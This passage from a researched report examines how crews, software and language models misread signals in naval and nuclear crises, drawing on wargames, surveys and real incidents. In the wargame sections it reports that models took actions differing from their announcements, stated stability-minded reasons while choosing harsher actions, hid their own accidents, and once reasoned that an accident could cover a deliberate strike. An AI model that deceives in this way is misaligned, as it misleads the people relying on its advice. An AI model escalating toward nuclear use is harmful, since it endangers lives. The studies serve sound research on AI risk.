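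The crew also had a recent reason to expect an attack. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had detected the jet but had not fired. In Bayesian terms, that attack raised the prior probability of an attack for every American ship that followed the Stark into the Gulf, and the battle with the gunboats raised it again.

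Software would not have misread the altitude out of fear, and it would not tire on long watches. Reifschneider cites a simulated surveillance task in which two-thirds of participants missed an obvious event in the area they were supposed to monitor, and experienced staff did no better than novices. Software can follow many contacts at once and apply the same test to each. Bhutia and colleagues' program took about a fiftieth of a second to assess each second of flight on a desktop computer.

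Programs can nevertheless make a mistake that resembles the Vincennes crew's. When Bhutia and colleagues combined evidence over time by a standard method, accuracy on intent fell to 85 percent because the program gave too much weight to early evidence. Their own method discards earlier evidence when new evidence conflicts with it sharply, which restored accuracy to 93 percent. This method suits a sudden attack by a fighter pilot better than repeated harassment, since the program might discard evidence that the same aircraft had already come close twice and turned away both times.

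Even with the correct altitude, a machine in the Vincennes's position could not have been sure of the aircraft's intent. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and its normal route brought it towards the ship. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and its pilots may never have realised the calls were meant for them. Under Bhutia and colleagues' definitions, an aircraft that the program recognised as an airliner would have been "suspicious" because it was pointing at the observer and closing. If the program could not tell whether the aircraft was an airliner or a bomber, the aircraft would have counted as a medium threat. The definitions allow a medium threat that behaves this way to be either suspicious or hostile.

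The Hessen's case gives even less support to replacing the crew. As far as the published account shows, nobody misread a screen. The crew did not know the drone was American, and they did not learn this by asking their allies. A program with the same inputs would also have faced an unidentified drone in an area where most such drones were hostile. A better link to the American command might have helped either the crew or the program.

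The accuracy figures above compare programs only with other programs, so they don't show whether a machine would read an ambiguous encounter better than a trained crew. The case for machines is therefore strongest where they need only measure something and report it correctly. A useful system for the Vincennes might simply have displayed "climbing" in large letters and repeated it until someone answered. The crew would still have had to believe it, and Popular Science's account points to the opposite danger, that soldiers in a hurry will trust a machine's assessment when it is wrong.

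## Do AI models and human–machine teams misread signals in simulated crises?

Researchers use wargames to study how people and machines interpret each other's warnings in a crisis. Players act as governments or commanders and choose their moves as a simulated dispute unfolds. The players used to be people, but since 2024 researchers have also given these roles to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which read a written account of the crisis and reply with a decision. No model in these studies steered a boat or interpreted a radar track, so the evidence applies mainly to software that advises a headquarters and only indirectly to software aboard a patrol craft.

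Deciding whether a player has misread a signal is also hard. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) analysed the actions taken in 475 real crises and noted that experts still disagree about which words and actions escalate a crisis and which calm it. A simulation can avoid this problem only if it records what the sender intended and what the receiver expected.

### RAND's game with human players

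An early study, RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020), drew on a wargame in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. Players could set how much autonomy the systems had, and they changed the settings to signal resolve and commitment. Letting a system act without permission in effect limited their own ability to back down.

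The systems' speed also led to inadvertent escalation. When machines on both sides respond within seconds, several exchanges can take place before anyone at headquarters understands the first one.

The game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that an ally may not see a switch from crewed to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. This is a prediction, not something the players observed. Deterrence used to require people to understand other people. Once machines take part, people must also understand machines, and machines must understand both people and each other. De-escalation is particularly hard to recognize because it often consists of doing less. A ship that slows down may be giving way or waiting for reinforcements.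 Its track alone isn't enough to tell which, but an officer might remember that a minister had offered talks that morning.

A single game can show that a chain of events is possible and alert planners to a problem they had missed, but it cannot show how often the chain would occur or whether autonomy caused it. The players might have been unusually bold, or the organisers' assumptions about reaction times might have made fast escalation likely. CSIS improved on this in its 2023 games by dividing players into groups at random, but it also tested how people respond to a rival's AI rather than how the AI responds to them.

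### The first tests of language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run simulated governments. Eight nations chose from 27 actions over 14 days, according to a summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

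Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with people in *Human vs. Machine*, using a scenario close to the encounters this report describes. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a confrontation between a carrier group and many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near Taiwan. The teams recommended rules for using a new autonomous weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the teams had to plan for China's response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams.

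GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the new weapon do the targeting more often. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that these models may be poor at simulating a particular opponent. The models are now old, and the study's method is more useful than its results.

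### What models announced and what they did

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, came closest to measuring how language models send and interpret signals. Payne, at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another, with each game between the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

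On every turn, a model first assessed the situation, including whether its rival's actions had matched its statements, and then predicted the rival's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. The models picked from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions of them.

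| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action within 50 points of the announcement | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Action at least 50 points higher | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Action at least 50 points lower | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Forecast within 50 points of the rival's action | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Forecast at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. But the 50-point margin for a match is wide at the bottom of the ladder. "Military Posturing" (large exercises and deployments) scores 40 and "Major Conventional Operations" (a full-scale assault) scores 80, so a government that announced exercises and launched an assault would count as having kept its word. The margin may be tolerable in a study of nuclear war, but most of the steps in an encounter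 at sea would fall within it.

Payne describes Claude as cunning because its actions usually matched its announcements at low levels but exceeded them at high ones. Actions that scored below 200 matched the announcement 84 percent of the time, while those that scored between 200 and 500 went beyond it 70 percent of the time. Sorting the turns by the action taken exaggerates this contrast, because an unexpectedly violent action lands in a higher group by definition.

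The timing of the announcements also limits what the game can show about warnings. According to the detailed account of the rules, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had acted. An announcement could therefore build or damage a reputation, but it could not warn the other side about the action that went with it, whereas a shot across the bows gives a captain a chance to turn before the next shot.

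The models could make conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that", to influence later turns. Payne counted 285 such threats, and the rival reduced its level of violence on the next turn after 27 percent of them. That is not far below Downes's 35 percent for compellence between real states, although Downes counted whole disputes. Payne does not report how often rivals reduced their violence without being threatened, so it is unclear how much the threats contributed. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the overall figure mostly describes how rivals responded to one model.

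### How well the models read each other

The forecasts in the table were often close, but some of the worst errors came when a deadline had changed the rival's incentives. In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the briefing said defeat would destroy the loser's regime and time would run out after 20 turns. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini noted this pattern of "'say-do' gaps" and predicted an all-out conventional effort next. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and chose several tactical nuclear strikes. An accident built into the game then raised the attack to all-out nuclear war.

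Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint. But by the paper's scores, GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had announced, and only the accident made the outcome differ. Gemini mistakenly relied on a record that GPT-5.2 had built while it still had time to recover, like a patrol craft that keeps its peacetime expectations in a crisis.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its rivals correctly inferred that it was reluctant to escalate, and this made the crisis worse because they escalated in response. They won all four of their games against it.

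Players did not have to do all the interpreting themselves, because a panel listed the rival's recent announcements beside its actions and marked whether each action matched the announcement or escalated beyond it. The game also displayed the worst nuclear surprises for longer than other turns, to imitate the way people remember betrayals. It did not do the same for unexpected restraint, which could have made a rival's peaceful turn harder to notice or trust.

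The accidents in Payne's study are its closest match to the ambiguous acts that worry navies. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level, even a nuclear alert, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three rungs. Only that player learned that the change was unintended. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The rivals treated the results as deliberate aggression, which Payne compares to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

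That comparison is fair only if an accident was a reasonable explanation given the information the rival had, and a rough calculation suggests that it often was. The rates in the table imply that actions exceeded announcements by 50 points or more on about 105 turns. If Payne recorded actions after accidents had raised them, as in the game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the 46 accidents could account for up to 44 percent of those turns. When a model had just had an accident itself, an accident on the other side was also a reasonable explanation.

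None of the models disclosed their own accidents to the rival, although the prompts invited them to consider it. Claude even reasoned that an accident its rival mistook for a deliberate move could provide cover for a real deliberate move. China and Iran, by contrast, readily offered innocent explanations after seizing American uncrewed craft.

### Did any model back down?

No model ever chose one of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. The models sometimes became less violent, but the mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

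Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to treat any concession as ruinous. A simpler explanation lies in the game's rules. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately. The briefings added that backing down would cause allies to defect or rivals to join in. Conceding in the game mainly lost a side territory, whereas a real government that concedes may save lives, win sanctions relief or avoid a war it does not want.

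The rules do not fully explain why no model offered a concession, since the smallest one scored only five points below returning to the starting line. But because none was offered, no model had to recognise one, and RAND's expectation about de-escalation remains untested.

### How much depends on the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got very different behaviour from a different game. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players. The players set their own aims and could make any move they liked instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again found a way out of the crisis. The players used nuclear weapons only when League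 and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

They ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the explicit goal or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. Still, their change to Red's instructions is the best evidence so far that a model's orders can cause it to escalate. Payne's games with deadlines also suggest this. GPT-5.2's average action scored 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one, while Claude's and Gemini's scores barely changed. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

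*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave GPT-5.2 and seven other models 76 short crisis scenarios and asked them to choose one of five levels of force in each. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 reached or passed the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of games. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a game offers many turns on which to cross that line and a single question offers one chance. Payne's count also mixes threats with attacks, because two of the levels above tactical nuclear use are threats.

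Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts overall, with rates from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They used a setting that allows some randomness in the model's output, and a navy could choose one that allows less. Still, a rival who watches a system in one encounter would learn less than it appears, because the system might have acted differently in the same circumstances.

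The choices also depended on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, nuclear threats and nuclear use averaged 31 percent of the models' choices when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the difference may reflect real doctrine.

Formal studies have not yet covered the models released in late 2026, but an informal test by Fitoussi (2026), *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, included Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had to decide whether to destroy an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, knowing that the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Playing the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs. When Fitoussi swapped only the country names, it struck the United States in none of 12 runs. Opus 5.5, from the same family, did not show this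 pattern, and Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version.

This result comes from a blog post with small samples, and it involved a choice about killing, with no signal to interpret. It is still a reason to test a new model rather than assume it behaves like its predecessor or related models. The different treatment of two Iranian drones near American carriers suggests that commanders need to consider who is approaching. But a navy would want to know whether its software was using a rival's record or just responding to the name.

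### Models beside human players

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, the most recent direct comparison with people, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) used four simulations that American universities had run with groups of business students. Three were about rivalry between states and one was about a wildfire. They gave the same briefings and menus of options to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

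In the first round, each model picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round, after events had moved on, agreement fell to 16 to 33 percent. Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would have agreed with the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students no better than chance. That figure is based on only 45 decisions, however, and different groups of students might have disagreed with one another almost as much.

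Models that disagree with students have not necessarily misread the crisis. The gap between the models' stated reasons and their actions is more interesting for signalling. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk. Anyone judging such a system's intentions from its explanations might expect it to act in a more conciliatory way than it does.

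In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever substitute for human players, because they cannot capture how strange people are, alone or in groups. League and Dawson accept that a game between models mainly reveals something about models, but argue that this is worth knowing if governments are going to consult models. They also point out that running one model a thousand times does not remove its biases, just as weighing a steak repeatedly does not correct for the butcher's thumb on the scale.

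### Has anyone varied how ambiguous a signal is?

No published experiment appears to have given a language model clearer and vaguer versions of the same signal and compared its responses. Several studies used ambiguous situations but did not vary the ambiguity. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, gave a human committee and a GPT-4 committee the same crisis, in which Chinese forces kept help from reaching a disabled American destroyer. The blocking ships might have been harassing the Americans or beginning a blockade. Lamparth and colleagues had China either escalate or try to preserve the status quo after the misfire, and both the experts and the models adjusted their plans. The study did not vary how clearly China showed which it was doing.

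In one of Payne's scenarios, intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the rival was preparing a nuclear first strike, but the background briefing for one of the two states rated its intelligence on the rival as only moderate, "with significant gaps". Claude, playing that state against Gemini, noticed the weaker rating and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini, playing the same state against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn, after its rival had announced a final nuclear warning three times in a row. The models faced different opponents, which could also have affected their choices, but Claude's response shows that a model can question an alarming report.

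### From a text game to a ship

Payne's text game leaves out most of the work of detecting a signal at sea. The models received the rival's action under an agreed name, such as "Limited Military Probing", so they never had to determine whether a blip was a boat or whether a shell was meant to miss. If a patrol craft's sensors mislabelled a close pass as an attack, even a model that reasoned well would start from false information.

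Remote supervisors may be in much the same position, however, since they too see an encounter through labels and short reports. Text games are a fair test of what happens once a signal has been labelled. The label is harder to control when models also act as umpires and decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model's language then determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulation. An umpire that described every ambiguous manoeuvre as a provocation would produce escalation whatever the players intended. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to inform policy or crisis response unless others can check the evidence that they are safe, and that for now they are best used to expose failures in the models.

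These results vary with the prompt, which is a good reason to distrust any single percentage. But a deployed system would have prompts too, in the form of its orders. An order to keep rivals out of a strait by Friday contains an explicit goal and a deadline, the two features that preceded the sharpest changes in behaviour in the games run by League and Dawson and by Payne. A navy could test several wordings of an order before sending the system to sea.

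A broader objection is that no government would let a language model make such decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders guard their authority too closely to hand over a nuclear launch, and notes that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the power to order one. This seems right about nuclear weapons but is less reassuring about patrol boats, which matter much less to a leader's authority. Even there, fixed rules and classifiers that monitor radar tracks are more likely to control the craft than a language model is, and these studies provide little evidence about such programs.

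A language model is more likely to be used in a crisis as an adviser, summarising reports or proposing responses for an officer to approve. Jensen and colleagues argue that this is a reason to study the models, because advice can shape a decision that a human formally makes. But none of the language-model experiments described here put a person and a model on the same team and measured whether the person caught or adopted the model's misreadings. Lamparth and colleagues kept the experts and the models in separate games, and Payne's games had no human players.

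According to AI Frontiers, opposing military AI systems will probably first interact in a live confrontation, because governments hide what their systems can do. Each side could rehearse by running its own models against each other, but it would have to guess which models the rival uses and what orders they have.

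## Is a misread signal less dangerous when no one is aboard?

If a crew or a program misreads a signal and opens fire, the danger depends largely on how the government that owns the damaged craft responds. That government may be more willing to let the matter drop if no one was aboard. Some scholars therefore think uncrewed craft make crises safer, while others expect governments to take risks with them that they would never take with a crew. Nearly all the evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft, and none of the experiments in this section involved autonomous craft.

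### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a pilot died. This time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) explains such differences by "remote-controlled restraint". A government that loses a drone has less need to destroy the weapon that hit it. Its officials are also less angry, and anger makes people more willing to take risks to punish an attacker. They can sometimes hide the loss altogether, because the other side has no prisoner to show on television.

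The two Russian losses differed in other ways, notably that the jet was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in six weeks. To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team of three to five played American planners helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had destroyed an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12 for the other three, with all four people aboard killed. The teams had 30 minutes to write a plan.

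None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, and shows of force. Their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the three teams that lost a crew also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

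If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed condition is 1 in 35. That is fairly strong evidence for so small an experiment, but the result was not quite as clear-cut as the totals suggest. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, the dissertation behind the article, Lin-Greenberg (2019) reports that one drone team first agreed to destroy the missile site and then settled for a show of force.

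The games also could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of deaths, because the crew of the crewed aircraft died. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in surveys of 78 American officers and 1,609 members of the American public. In the survey scenario, a rival shot down a reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace, and respondents chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site.

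| What was lost | Officers choosing an airstrike | Officers choosing an airstrike or show of force | Public choosing an airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike or show of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |
| A crewed aircraft; pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| A crewed aircraft; pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| A crewed aircraft; pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |

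People wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The evidence from officers is limited because each group had only about 20 people, and support for airstrikes differed by just two officers between the lost-drone and rescued-pilot groups. The much larger public sample shows the same pattern, and Lin-Greenberg also found it in a sample of 158 officers.

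The respondents were all American, and the wargame teams had no live opponent. Most respondents and teams were also judging a single loss. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare. One of the drone teams threatened to retaliate with force next time, so a rival would have been seriously mistaken to take its mild first response as permission to shoot down another drone.

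### A half-rung on the ladder

Shugart applies similar reasoning to a crisis between the United States and China. Two governments under pressure to act could relieve that pressure by attacking each other's uncrewed craft, which would show, without killing anyone, that they were prepared to use force. Shugart calls this a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. Without that option, a government might have to choose between another protest and an attack on a crewed ship.

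Shugart recognises that the half-rung could make clashes more common. In what strategists call the "stability-instability paradox", confidence that a conflict will not become a major war encourages smaller fights. Uncrewed craft could lead to more fighting with less bloodshed, and governments might find that fighting easier to stop. The Center for a New American Security's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) suggests that in a full-blown crisis one or both sides might even set aside agreements protecting uncrewed craft, because they would want something expendable.

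Attacking an uncrewed craft is a smaller escalation than attacking a crewed one only if both sides see it that way. After Iran shot down a US RQ-4 drone in 2019, the United States came close enough to an airstrike that Iran could not safely have assumed it would hold back. The attacker also has to know that the craft is empty. And because such an attack puts little at risk, it is weak evidence of resolve, as is an uncrewed patrol. A government that sinks a drone boat and gets no concession may feel that it has to sink several more or attack a crewed vessel.

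### People are quicker to shoot at drones

Lin-Greenberg's research found restraint after a drone is lost, but it also found that people are readier to shoot one down. He gave the 78 officers another scenario, in which an armed aircraft approached a coalition base in the Middle East without answering radio calls. Rival aircraft had approached five times in the past week, but this one had come closer. Fifty-one percent of the officers were prepared to shoot the aircraft down when it was a drone, compared with 10 percent when it was a crewed attack jet. Most preferred to send fighters to intercept the jet. In a public sample of 303, the figures were 36 percent for the drone and 9 percent for the jet.

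The officers also interpreted the approach of a drone differently from that of a jet. When explaining their choice, 59 percent of those facing a drone referred to hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36 percent of those facing a jet. One officer suggested that the jet's radio might be broken. In a wargame version, all three teams facing a jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a pilot who was lost or defecting. The teams facing a drone were more likely to assume that it had come on purpose. Only two of those four teams questioned this assumption, both briefly.

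This matters more for ambiguous signals than the restraint after a loss does. A drone with a broken link may fail to answer radio calls, just as a pilot with a broken radio does, so the officers had at least as much reason to doubt that the drone was hostile. Perhaps they found it easier to imagine the pilot's difficulties. They may also have looked harder for an innocent explanation when a mistake would have killed someone. A warning or an accident involving an uncrewed craft therefore seems more likely to be misread as an attack, even if the resulting loss causes less anger.

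Real encounters show a similar difference. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) notes that NATO countries have typically tried to shoot down Russian drones in their airspace. By contrast, when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

Governments may also send drones on missions they would not give a crew. Lin-Greenberg asked the 78 officers about a mission to destroy a chemical weapons plant, with an even chance that the enemy would attack the American force. Sixty-three percent would launch it with drones, 31 percent with crewed bombers and 8 percent with ground troops. Among 303 members of the public, however, the type of force made no significant difference.

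Moral hazard is economists' term for the tendency to take more risks when the harm will fall on someone or something else. Panter, a former American naval officer, applied the idea to ships in 2023. If a navy thinks its uncrewed vessels are unlikely to cause escalation, it may send them closer to a rival's coast or defences. The rival could then conclude that the vessels are preparing the way for an attack.

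On 10 February 2018, Iran sent an armed drone from Syria into Israeli airspace. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Iran would hardly have risked a crewed aircraft against Israel's air defences. Israel shot down the drone and then bombed the base it had come from, and Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s. Israel then attacked Syrian air defences and other military positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended only after Russia intervened.

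That is a plausible guess about Iran's reasoning, but the order of events supports Lin-Greenberg too. Israel escalated because an armed drone had entered its airspace, and again because it had lost a crewed jet. Iran's loss of the drone did not drive the escalation. So even if the drone's owner shows restraint, the state the drone approaches can still escalate.

It is also hard to show that the lack of a crew caused a particular reckless act. The Forge and Panter both suggest that Russia harassed the American Reaper in 2023 because it expected no serious response. Yet Panter mentions that Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British reconnaissance plane in late 2022, so Russian pilots evidently took risks around crewed aircraft as well.

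### Fewer escalations per encounter, but more encounters

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, accepts that drones make confrontations more frequent but argues that each one is less likely to grow into a wider conflict. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on the size of the two effects. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that two navies replace all their crewed patrols with uncrewed ones. Each encounter becomes a quarter as likely to escalate, but there are six times as many:

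- crewed: 100 encounters a year × a 1 in 100 chance of escalation = 1 escalation a year
- uncrewed: 600 encounters a year × a 1 in 400 chance of escalation = 1.5 escalations a year

Each encounter is much safer, but the total risk rises by half because there are so many more encounters. The total would have fallen if encounters had increased less than fourfold. If the navies kept their crewed patrols and added the uncrewed ones, they could expect 2.5 escalations a year.

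To replace the invented figure of one quarter with a real one, researchers would need records of crewed and uncrewed encounters in the same waters and years, with the same definition of escalation for both. The records would have to include encounters in which nothing happened. Navies log many of these but publish few, and governments sometimes deny losing drones, as Russia did in 2015. If the public hears mainly about the encounters that go wrong, encounters in general will seem more dangerous than they are.

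To replace the six, researchers would need to know how often a navy's craft met a rival's before and after it switched to uncrewed patrols. They would also need to compare that navy with a similar one that had not switched, because a worsening dispute can increase the number of both patrols and drones. The number of encounters and the chance that each one escalates may also affect each other. If repeated losses make a government less patient, the chance of escalation per encounter will rise as encounters multiply.

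Lin-Greenberg's surveys cannot supply these figures, but they allow a rough check on whether restraint after a loss is enough to offset the greater willingness to launch and shoot down drones. The officers were about twice as willing to launch a mission with drones as with crewed aircraft, and about five times as willing to shoot down an intruding drone as a crewed aircraft. They were about 0.37 times as willing to order an airstrike after losing a drone as after a pilot's death. Multiplying these three ratios gives nearly four times as many retaliatory airstrikes with drones as with crewed aircraft. The same calculation using the public's answers gives about 1.3 times as many.

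Neither result is a forecast, because the three questions described different missions and people's choices in a survey don't show how often governments act. The calculation also counts a single airstrike as an escalation, even though the two sides might stop there. But it uses the comparison most favourable to drones, since support for airstrikes was lower when the pilot survived. Even a large drop in the desire to retaliate can be too small to offset everyone's greater willingness to take risks beforehand.

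### One boat or a whole fleet

Panter's more basic objection is that the reassuring evidence treats each loss separately. Most uncrewed vessels will work and share data with other vessels, both crewed and uncrewed. An attacker who hacks one boat might get into the network and disable many others. The owner would then lose part of its ability to see or defend itself, and might strike before it lost the rest. Small uncrewed craft that scout for a fleet are also a natural first target for anyone planning a larger attack, so their owner has reason to worry about losing even one.

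Underwater craft could cause a worse misunderstanding. A navy might scatter small, unarmed sonar vehicles widely because it considers them harmless. If the vehicles began to find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines, the rival could fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It might then feel pressure to use its weapons while it still could.

Faults are harder to diagnose without a crew. An aerial drone usually returns within hours to a base where technicians can examine it. An uncrewed ship may stay at sea far longer, and if it starts behaving strangely, its owner may not know whether a part has failed or an enemy has interfered with it. If the ship stops communicating, its owner faces much the same uncertainty as the captain of a vessel it approaches.

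People aboard may not notice a fault. The Forge describes the 1972 crash of Eastern Airlines Flight 401, in which the crew were so busy with a faulty indicator light that they missed the autopilot's slow descent into the Florida Everglades. But a crew at least has a chance to see the problem and act on the spot, whereas a supervisor ashore may be watching several craft through the same sensors and links that have failed.

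Panter adds that the more independently a vessel operates, the harder it is to tell whether anyone intended what it did. Its government chose the software but may not have foreseen how the vessel would behave in a particular encounter. If the government calls a close approach a mistake, the rival may not know whether to believe it.

These arguments are about what could happen, and Panter says navies have too little experience with uncrewed vessels to draw evidence-based conclusions. That inexperience is also a reason not to assume that Lin-Greenberg's results for single aircraft will hold for fleets of boats.

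### Could two machines start a flash war?

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) identifies the need to fight at machine speed as one way autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, as happened in RAND's wargame.

Suppose two uncrewed boats follow these rules. Boat A points its fire-control radar at any craft that does the same to it, and fires a warning shot if the other craft's radar is still on after ten seconds. Boat B shoots back at anything that fires near it. A fault switches on B's radar. A responds with its own radar, waits ten seconds and fires a warning shot, and B fires at A. The fault has led to an exchange of fire in less than 15 seconds. Both programs followed their rules, and each navy could have defended its rules as cautious.

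People who worry about such a "flash war" often compare it to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. American regulators found that an investment firm had started to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts tied to the level of the market. The firm's program matched its pace to the amount of trading, whatever the price. High-speed programs bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which increased trading and so made the firm's program sell faster. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds.

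The crash is good evidence that programs that each seem sensible can together produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is a poorer guide to how quickly this could happen at sea. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in seconds without anything having to move, while a boat travelling at 30 knots needs two minutes to cover a nautical mile and carries a limited supply of ammunition. A supervisor therefore has some time to interrupt a dangerous manoeuvre, but much less to interrupt an exchange of radar signals, jamming or missiles.

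In other respects, the comparison with a flash crash makes a flash war look easier to stop than it would be. Falling prices eventually attract buyers who think shares are cheap, which helps to halt the fall, but gunfire has no similar calming effect on a patrol boat. The exchange could also pause everyone's trading at once, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. No one has the authority to pause two rival fleets, and the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

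A pause could also do more harm to a navy than to a trader. CNAS argues that since missiles arrived, the side that attacks effectively first has tended to win at sea. A commander who expects a larger battle might therefore refuse to wait even five seconds. This concern applies mainly to armed fleets already close to war. Even if two lone patrol boats destroyed each other very quickly, their governments would still have hours to decide how to respond.

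### When an uncrewed craft kills someone

In Lin-Greenberg's shootdown experiments, the drone was always what got shot down, and the reasons for restraint were that nobody had died and the owner had lost only a machine. Neither reason applies if an uncrewed boat misreads a fishing vessel's approach and kills its crew. The government deciding how to respond has then lost citizens, and it has no obvious reason to be less angry just because the boat that killed them was uncrewed.

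The Forge uses the case of Iran Air Flight 655, which the United States shot down in 1988, to show how a victim may interpret such an error. The United States called it an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as a deliberate attack, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The mistake was mainly the crew's, so the case is better evidence of how people react to a fatal error than of how often machines make one. Iran did not go to war with the United States over the airliner, and it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month, but anger over the deaths lasted for decades.

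If a government's software killed people, the government could blame a fault, and that explanation might be easier to believe than a claim that trained officers had mistaken an airliner for a fighter. But other boats running the same software might have the same fault. The victims' government could reasonably demand that all of them leave the area, and its captains might start firing at them from further away. The government that owned the boats would have to withdraw a whole patrol during a dispute or keep using boats it had just called defective.

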